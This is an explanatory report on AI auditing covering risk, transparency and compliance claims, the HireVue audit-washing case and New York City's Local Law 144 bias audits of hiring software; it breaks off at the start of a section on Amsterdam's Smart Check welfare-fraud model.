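# Risk management, transparency and regulatory compliance as goals of AI audits

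## What an AI audit is and what it is said to achieve

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a specific AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable for the result. Some laws require audits, some companies commission them voluntarily, and journalists and academics carry them out without asking permission. Proponents expect audits to reduce the risks of AI, show that a system is free of bias, inform the public and verify that a system complies with the law. These are different goals, and evidence about whether audits achieve one may not show whether they achieve the others.

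Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces AI auditing to several older practices. Financial auditing took its modern form after 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors inspect workplaces, food production and aviation. Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented CVs and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Financial auditors mainly provide "comfort", a term Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whereas the experimenters often wanted to expose an injustice. AI auditing has inherited both motives, along with some confusion. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 works on AI audits that look beyond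 the model to the system around it. They found that nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and that there were large gaps between this work and what is expected of an audit in older fields.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that scores job applicants' CVs and picks whom a recruiter will interview. One employer used the tool on 1,000 applicants last year, and an outside firm is now auditing the tool. The company and its numbers are invented.

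The target of the audit is the version of the tool that this employer ran, with the cut-off score it chose. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require a concrete target like this and exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained themselves. The audit criteria are the standards against which the auditor judges the target, for instance that the tool must not select women much less often than men. The evidence might include score logs, the model, design documents and interviews with staff. The auditor uses this evidence to reach a conclusion on each criterion, then publishes or delivers a report. The follow-up is whatever the vendor, its customers or a regulator does about the findings. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the consequences their authors wanted.

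A model evaluation can supply evidence for an audit without being one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or its developer, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process by which a qualified party gives others assurance, and it may include both. If the vendor's engineers find that the tool agrees with recruiters 85% of the time, they have evaluated it but not audited it, because nobody independent has checked the tool or said how much agreement is enough. Evaluations also tend to cover only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Yet much can go wrong outside the model. For example, recruiters may contact mostly the people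 on the first page of results, even if the last person on that page scored barely higher than the first person on the next.

A risk assessment is more open-ended than an audit. It yields something like a ranked list of possible harms, whereas an audit has to reach an outcome that others can act on, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024). Organisations usually assess their own risks. For example, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes the UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit for the public sector, published in September 2026, as self-assessment, most of which needs no audit.

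A certificate shows that an assessment had a favorable result. It circulates more widely than the audit report but contains less information. It also goes out of date quickly because vendors keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

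### Payment, access and assurance

Researchers disagree about which auditors count as "internal" or "external". Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has any contract with the audited firm. Lam and colleagues call the same auditor "external" if strong safeguards protect it from conflicts of interest. Stating who pays the auditor and who grants it access is clearer than using either label.

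In an internal audit, the firm's own staff examine the system, separately from the engineers who built it. They can have excellent access, but their employer decides who reads the result. In a commissioned audit, the firm pays an outside body, gives it access and negotiates what it may publish. In an uninvited audit, the auditor finds its own funding and works with whatever it can obtain without the firm's help. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, in which the journalists reported racial bias. Birhane and colleagues point out that uninvited auditors struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the companies they study. Lam and colleagues do not count such work as auditing because the auditor lacks formal access. That definition may suit assurance firms, but it would exclude the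 work with the fewest ties to the company being examined.

Commissioned audits vary enormously. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two from the hiring industry. HireVue, which sells algorithmically scored interviews and tests, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA examined documents about one assessment and spoke with staff and outside groups, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models. Researchers from Northeastern University examined seven models from the vendor pymetrics, some of them chosen at random, with access to data and source code. They did not tell pymetrics beforehand what the examination would involve, received their grant before delivering results and kept the right to publish. Brookings links the difference to money, since ORCAA depended on such clients and the academics did not. That explanation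 is plausible, but two cases are too few to establish it.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. In accounting, "reasonable" assurance is high but not absolute, and "limited" assurance is lower. For the CV tool, limited assurance might mean reading the vendor's spreadsheet and asking about anything odd, while reasonable assurance might mean obtaining the raw logs, checking that they are complete and recalculating every figure. An accountant who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion, which must state plainly that the accountant is giving no opinion and explain why. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no comparable, widely accepted set of outcomes, so readers can easily mistake an auditor's silence on a point for approval.

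Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues believe that the best current practice reaches only the first level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

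### "The system complies"

Regulatory compliance is the claim that a system meets a rule, and of the four claims it suits auditing best. Lam and colleagues, who all work for the audit firm BABL AI, designed their "criterion audit" to test compliance and modelled it on financial auditing. The auditor breaks a law or standard into criteria that evidence can show to be met or unmet. After the auditor defines the scope, the company submits documents for each criterion and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation. The published report states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, and a certificate follows.

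Lam and colleagues favour audits in which the company does the testing and the auditor checks the tests. They argue that auditors who run their own tests lose the independence needed to judge them, and that checking is cheaper for firms with many algorithms. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. They also disclose that BABL AI has a business interest in the spread of audits, which is relevant to their recommendation of the cheaper method.

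Good evidence of compliance would cover every condition of the rule, including how customers use the system, but auditors usually get only the company's own paperwork. A finding of compliance also covers only what the rule requires. Suppose the city where the employer operates requires a yearly outside audit of hiring tools and publication of the selection rates for men and women. The vendor does both, so the CV tool complies, but nobody has examined whether it also satisfies discrimination law. Vendors do blur this distinction. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a public summary of a BABL AI audit under New York City's hiring law, states that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant", without specifying which laws it means.

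### "The system is free of bias"

This claim is neither true nor false until someone names a measure, a set of groups and a population. Last year 600 men and 400 women applied to the employer, and the tool selected 150 of the men (25%) and 88 of the women (22%). The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.88. This satisfies the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

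Among the women, the tool selected 80 of the 300 under 50 but only 8 of the 100 who were 50 or older, so the older women's selection rate was less than a third of the younger women's. The comparison between men and women also changes if it includes only applicants who were qualified for the job. If 200 of the men and 150 of the women were qualified, and the tool selected 120 of those men (60%) and 60 of those women (40%), the ratio of the women's rate to the men's drops to 0.67. These figures are all consistent with each other, but an auditor couldn't infer much from them about a different employer with different applicants.

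To support the claim, an auditor would want results from actual applicants in every relevant group, along with some independent evidence of who was qualified. That evidence is very hard to get because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. So auditors usually collect selection rates for the groups they have data on. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) records bias tests at HireVue by gender, age, race and ethnicity, and reports that data on disability and religion were often missing. To check accuracy, ORCAA asked whether HireVue's models predicted the scores that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests or that trained human reviewers would have given, though a model can match reviewers' scores by reproducing their prejudices.

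An AI system could do well on every measure and still be unfair. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

### "The system is transparent"

Transparency depends on who is informed and about what. The vendor of the CV tool publishes a long report on its website that includes the tool's selection rates. The regulator and employers thinking of buying the tool can now read them. A rejected applicant has the most at stake, but she gains nothing if she never learned that software scored her CV.

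To test this claim, researchers would list the intended readers and what each should learn, then check whether they had learned it, perhaps by asking a sample of applicants how the employer had assessed them and how they could object. Auditors more often check that a document exists. ORCAA did hear from outside groups, and reported that some candidates did not understand what HireVue was looking for in its assessment. Lam and colleagues write that most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

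Brundage and colleagues defend part of this secrecy. They argue that many details about the safety and security of advanced AI are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret, so an auditor should read them on the public's behalf and publish conclusions. The public then sees the auditor's judgement but not the system itself, so the arrangement depends on the auditor doing the job well.

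### "The audit reduces risk"

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that transparency alone does not address concerns about risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, and risk management as the coordinated activities by which an organisation directs and controls itself with regard to risk. Its voluntary framework sorts these activities into four functions. For the CV tool, "govern" would mean giving a named person the power to withdraw it. The vendor would work out whom the tool could harm and how ("map"), estimate those harms ("measure"), and decide what to fix first or whether to stop selling the tool ("manage").

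The framework leaves organisations to decide, within the law, how much risk is acceptable. A vendor can therefore follow it and still leave a risk that applicants would not have accepted. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, calls the risk that remains after treatment "residual risk" and notes that it falls directly on users and on the people the system affects. NIST left it to later work to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. NIST is now revising the text, after a White House plan of July 2025 ordered the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so an auditor who uses the framework as criteria should state which version.

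An audit against such a framework can establish that a process exists, but "reduces risk" is a causal claim that less harm will follow than if there had been no audit. The CV tool in the earlier example turned away 80 qualified men and 90 qualified women, or 17 qualified people per 100 applicants. Suppose the vendor retrains it after the audit and the figure falls to 14. Suppose also that the good report helps sales, so that the tool screens 30,000 applicants a year instead of 10,000, replacing human recruiters for the other 20,000. If the recruiters turned away 20 qualified people per 100 applicants, the number of qualified people turned away each year falls from 5,700 to 4,200, but if they turned away only 10, it rises from 3,700 to 4,200, although the tool has improved. NIST lists this need for a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring risk, along with the gap between results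 in a laboratory and in real use.

A company might have made some of the same changes without an audit. ORCAA recorded that HireVue was already testing for adverse impact and balancing its training data before the audit, and had begun to phase out the scoring of facial movements. Other changes, such as new instructions for candidates, came afterwards. To credit an audit with a reduction in harm, researchers would need to compare the harm at similar companies or offices with and without audits. Auditors usually collect a list of risks, test results from a single date and a plan of repairs instead. ORCAA stated that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of its repairs without checking them.

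### Audit washing

Companies can benefit commercially when people believe an audit examined more than it did. Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing and warns that a bad audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to prevent.

HireVue's audit became the standard example. ORCAA, the auditor, wrote that its work was not comprehensive and that the use case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, but HireVue's press release (2021) called it "a representative use case". ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments", meaning the pre-built ones it had examined, worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue quoted this sentence but replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the finding seemed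 to apply to the company's assessments in general, although the release also mentioned early-career hiring. Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. The Markup used the case in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) to ask whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are just good publicity.

Market incentives push in the same direction. Where standards are loose, a company can look for the auditor most likely to approve, which accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues say that in AI little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass. The vendor of the CV tool can truthfully print "independently audited for bias" on its home page even though the tool selected 8 of 100 older women.

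## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make employers obtain independent audits of the software they use for hiring. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored it, wanted to curb unjust hiring and promote equality, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). The law requires employers to obtain an audit, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. It sets no pass mark, so employers don't have to prove that their software is free of racial and gender bias, although *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites news reports that they would.

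### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The law covers them only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening job applicants or candidates for promotion. In 2023 the department narrowed this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

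Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose two employers license the CV-scoring tool from the previous section. One interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other also sets a written exercise and gives it slightly more weight than the score, so it needs no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. Groves and colleagues read the public comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups had asked the city to delete "substantially assist" because employers could use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it.

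An employer that uses a covered tool must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, must not work for the employer or the vendor, and must not have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions. The vendor has no duties under the law, but it may commission an audit and offer it to customers.

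For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. These categories do not include age or disability, so an audit of the CV tool would not have revealed that it selected only 8 of 100 women aged 50 or older. Unlike fairness measures based on error rates, the formula also does not account for which applicants were qualified.

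For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. But an employer may interview far fewer than half of its applicants. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, women's chance of an interview is 43% of men's, but the employer would still publish 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

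Another example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. That is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978 and is not the legal test for discrimination. The city uses the rule's formula but not its threshold. The department tells employers that the city's law requires no specific action whatever the result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

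The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website before it uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

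### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They searched careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

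The collection was also hard to preserve. Some employers and auditors erased the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it, so they left it out. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of their 25 reports for 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

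In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. In the rest, the researchers saw no clear pattern in which groups were favoured.

The 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and some groups are tiny, so a tool that treats everyone alike can easily produce one ratio below 0.8 by chance. In the department's first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of this noise. But as a result, audits often omitted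 the ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

The data used in the audits is a more serious problem. The law calls for "historical data" from actual use of the tool, and 75% of the reports used it. Another 16% used "test data", and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Employers may use test data when they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has not defined that term or set any standards for test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough applicants, random scores give every group an impact ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

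Historical data can also mislead, because auditors may pool data from several employers. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. A small employer uses the same tool with a different cut-off, and it selects 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.40, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. The small employer may publish the pooled figure as long as it gave the auditor its data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. The employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job.

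Readers of a published audit could seldom tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some identical results. DCI Consulting Group had conducted all of them. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why the results matched, but a plausible reason is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows.

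The law requires employers to disclose when they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. They could not identify the job in 62%, though the law does not require anyone to state it. Without a version number, it was also unclear whether a change between 2023 and 2024 reflected a different tool or just different applicants.

Companies still drew broad conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The examples they cite are audits of Eightfold's matching software by BABL AI,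 which employs Lam and colleagues. Like Lam and colleagues, Gerchick and colleagues want audits to end in a clear opinion, but only under published guidelines for basing that opinion on the numbers. New York has no such guidelines.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants can decline to state their sex or race, and some employers never ask. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. They left out at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several they left out far more than they included.

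Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that *x* further applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio.

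Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The table shows what the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be under various assumptions about those 40.

| The 40 unknown applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.90 |
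| 40 women, all rejected | 45 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.64 |
| 40 women, all selected | 85 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 1.21 |
| 40 women, 19 of them selected | 64 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.91 |
| 15 women, all selected, and 25 men, all rejected | 60 of 115 | 50 of 125 | 1.30 |

If all 40 were women, the ratio could therefore lie anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. At 1.21, women would have the highest selection rate, so under the city's formula their impact ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.82. These limits assume that the men's rate stays fixed, but the last row shows that a mixture of men and women can push the ratio further. The men's impact ratio there is only 0.77, so a tool that seemed to disadvantage women slightly would fail the four-fifths rule for men.

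For small groups, the limits are so wide that the published ratio is almost meaningless. The department's first example includes 41 Native American applicants, whose impact ratio is 0.85, and 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 belonged to this group, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

Across the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Because the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group, Gerchick and colleagues also calculated the limits assuming that they had the same demographic mix as the known applicants, and the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how often the audits can't rule out a ratio below 0.8. They are not estimates of how many tools are biased, since a tool would rarely reject every applicant who left a question blank.

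Employers could narrow the range without learning more about the applicants, because they already know whom the tool selected. In the table's fourth row, the tool selected 19 of the 40 unknown applicants, so the ratio would be 0.91 if all 40 were women. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants along with limits like these. The current rules require only the number of people left out.

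The department forbids auditors to fill in missing demographic data by inferring anyone's sex or race, for instance from names. That removes one source of error, but an employer without demographic data may use test data instead, which can be further from reality than a guess. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that guessing continues anyway. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population.

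### Employers that publish nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law from the job seeker's perspective. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent work such as retail or restaurant jobs.

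Wright and colleagues found no published audit for about 95% of the employers they studied, but they argue that nobody outside a company can know whether it broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the one it uses. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or be keeping a finished audit secret. Because only the employer knows whether it needed an audit, the absence of one is not evidence of a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

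The same problem affects the results that employers do publish. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. Most of the gap may come from counting audits rather than single ratios. If nine in 386 ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, roughly four in ten audits with 23 ratios each would contain at least one low ratio.

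Wright and colleagues suspect that employers are withholding bad results. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, and it did not reply when the researchers asked about the report. This evidence is suggestive but depends largely on the impressions of a few auditors.

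Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Interviewees described a second way in which published results could look too good. The rules leave the choice of data largely open, and one auditor explained that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditor said they would never do this. Even honest auditors had trouble obtaining data, because employers must arrange the audit but vendors often hold the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and their confidentiality agreements with employers made access harder. Some clients who did not record race or gender believed this meant their tools could not be biased.

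The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought an auditor should only assess, as in finance, while others sold advice on fixing the problems they found. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits and considered it independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who has an employment relationship with the employer.

The audits did little for job applicants. The students who failed to find an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average, and they often confused audits with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Auditors do not have to state that a lower ratio means a larger disparity.

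### Enforcement

The city has relied on complaints to find violations. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had reviewed what 32 companies had posted and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also found that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. When they called the city's 311 hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls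 never reached the department, so a shortage of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to train its staff, route complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show whether an employer's claim to be exempt is true, which a published summary cannot. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, as does DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both firms sell services to worried employers, and DCI carries out bias audits.

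Evidence from 2026 on enforcement is mixed. The law firm WilmerHale reported in November, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), that the department had more money and staff and had become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. This describes the department's work in general, which covers far more than hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, and no fine has come to light since. The department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentions no cases and still carries a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. A briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cited the Comptroller's findings in August as evidence of significant gaps. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), the City Council ordered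 a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The legal risks of publishing and correcting a low ratio

An employer with a bad audit result faces a legal conflict because Local Law 144 requires it to publish impact ratios that others can use against it under anti-discrimination law. Under US law, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact", which means that a hiring practice screens out one group disproportionately without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. A low impact ratio does not prove disparate impact, but it is the usual starting point for a claim. Wright and colleagues point out that the city requires auditors to use the same equations used in disparate impact investigations, but gives employers no protection when they publish the results. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out liability and could help a plaintiff.

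They suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients to break the city's law. They put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. But a case can also cost less. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle what they describe as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Their argument therefore depends less on the size of the fine than on the very small chance of having to pay it. The risk of a discrimination case also doesn't deter every employer from complying, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected include a ratio below 0.8.

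An employer that publishes a low ratio today faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2023. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal statute against discrimination at work. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a memo cannot change the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under it. The city's Commission on Human Rights also enforces a separate anti-discrimination law.

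A safe harbour, a promise that regulators or courts will not hold a published audit against the employer, would make publication less risky. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered one. A safe harbour that covered private lawsuits would disadvantage applicants, because people whom a tool had wrongly rejected could read the evidence but not use it in court.

Correcting the impact ratio can create a different legal problem. Suppose a tool selects everyone who scores at least 70, which means 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.76. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 68 for women only, the tool selects four more women and the ratio rises to 0.84. But the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. It is debatable whether every AI score counts as such a test, but few employers will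 want to litigate the question. The employer could instead lower the cut-off to 65 for everyone. If the tool then selected 60 men and 50 women, the ratio would be 0.83, but the employer would have 22 more people to interview. The employer could also look for the part of the score that causes the gap and check whether the job requires what it measures, but this is slower and requires the vendor's help.

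The city's law gives no guidance on any of this. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 every year and fully comply. It can also raise the ratio to 0.84 in a way that would count as an improvement in the city's audit but that a federal court might find unlawful.

### The case for the law

Most of the auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which is always bad but which the later ones depend on. The comparison has some merit, because before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. The law's defects are so well documented because it produced reports that outsiders could examine. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the 116 audits into an open dataset, and their recommendations for fixing the defects include a public repository of audits,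 a standard format, a duty to keep old reports online and registration of the audit with the regulator before an employer uses the tool.

The law may also have changed what happens inside companies. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit gave clients a single document about their AI system and got them to think about responsible use. Wright and colleagues think the most promising effect is that employers have to stop, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. These accounts come from people who sell audits and from researchers' informed guesses. Nobody has compared hiring outcomes at employers with and without audits.

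Some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even without any enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses them widely but not for jobs in New York City. Dropping a tool removes any bias it introduced, but reduces discrimination only if the people who now read the applications are fairer than the tool was. No law requires employers to publish the selection rates of human reviewers.

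## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

New York's law makes employers publish figures on bias but does not require them to improve those figures. Amsterdam set itself a harder task with Smart Check, a machine-learning model it developed between 2019 and 2023 to flag welfare applications for investigation. The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias.

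Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, among other things. When journalists asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, the city agreed at once. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw then investigated it together. Their main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

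### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's first check. It hoped the model would flag fewer people, find more of the applications that contained errors and treat groups fairly. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive too much benefit must pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch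 as many fraudsters as possible.

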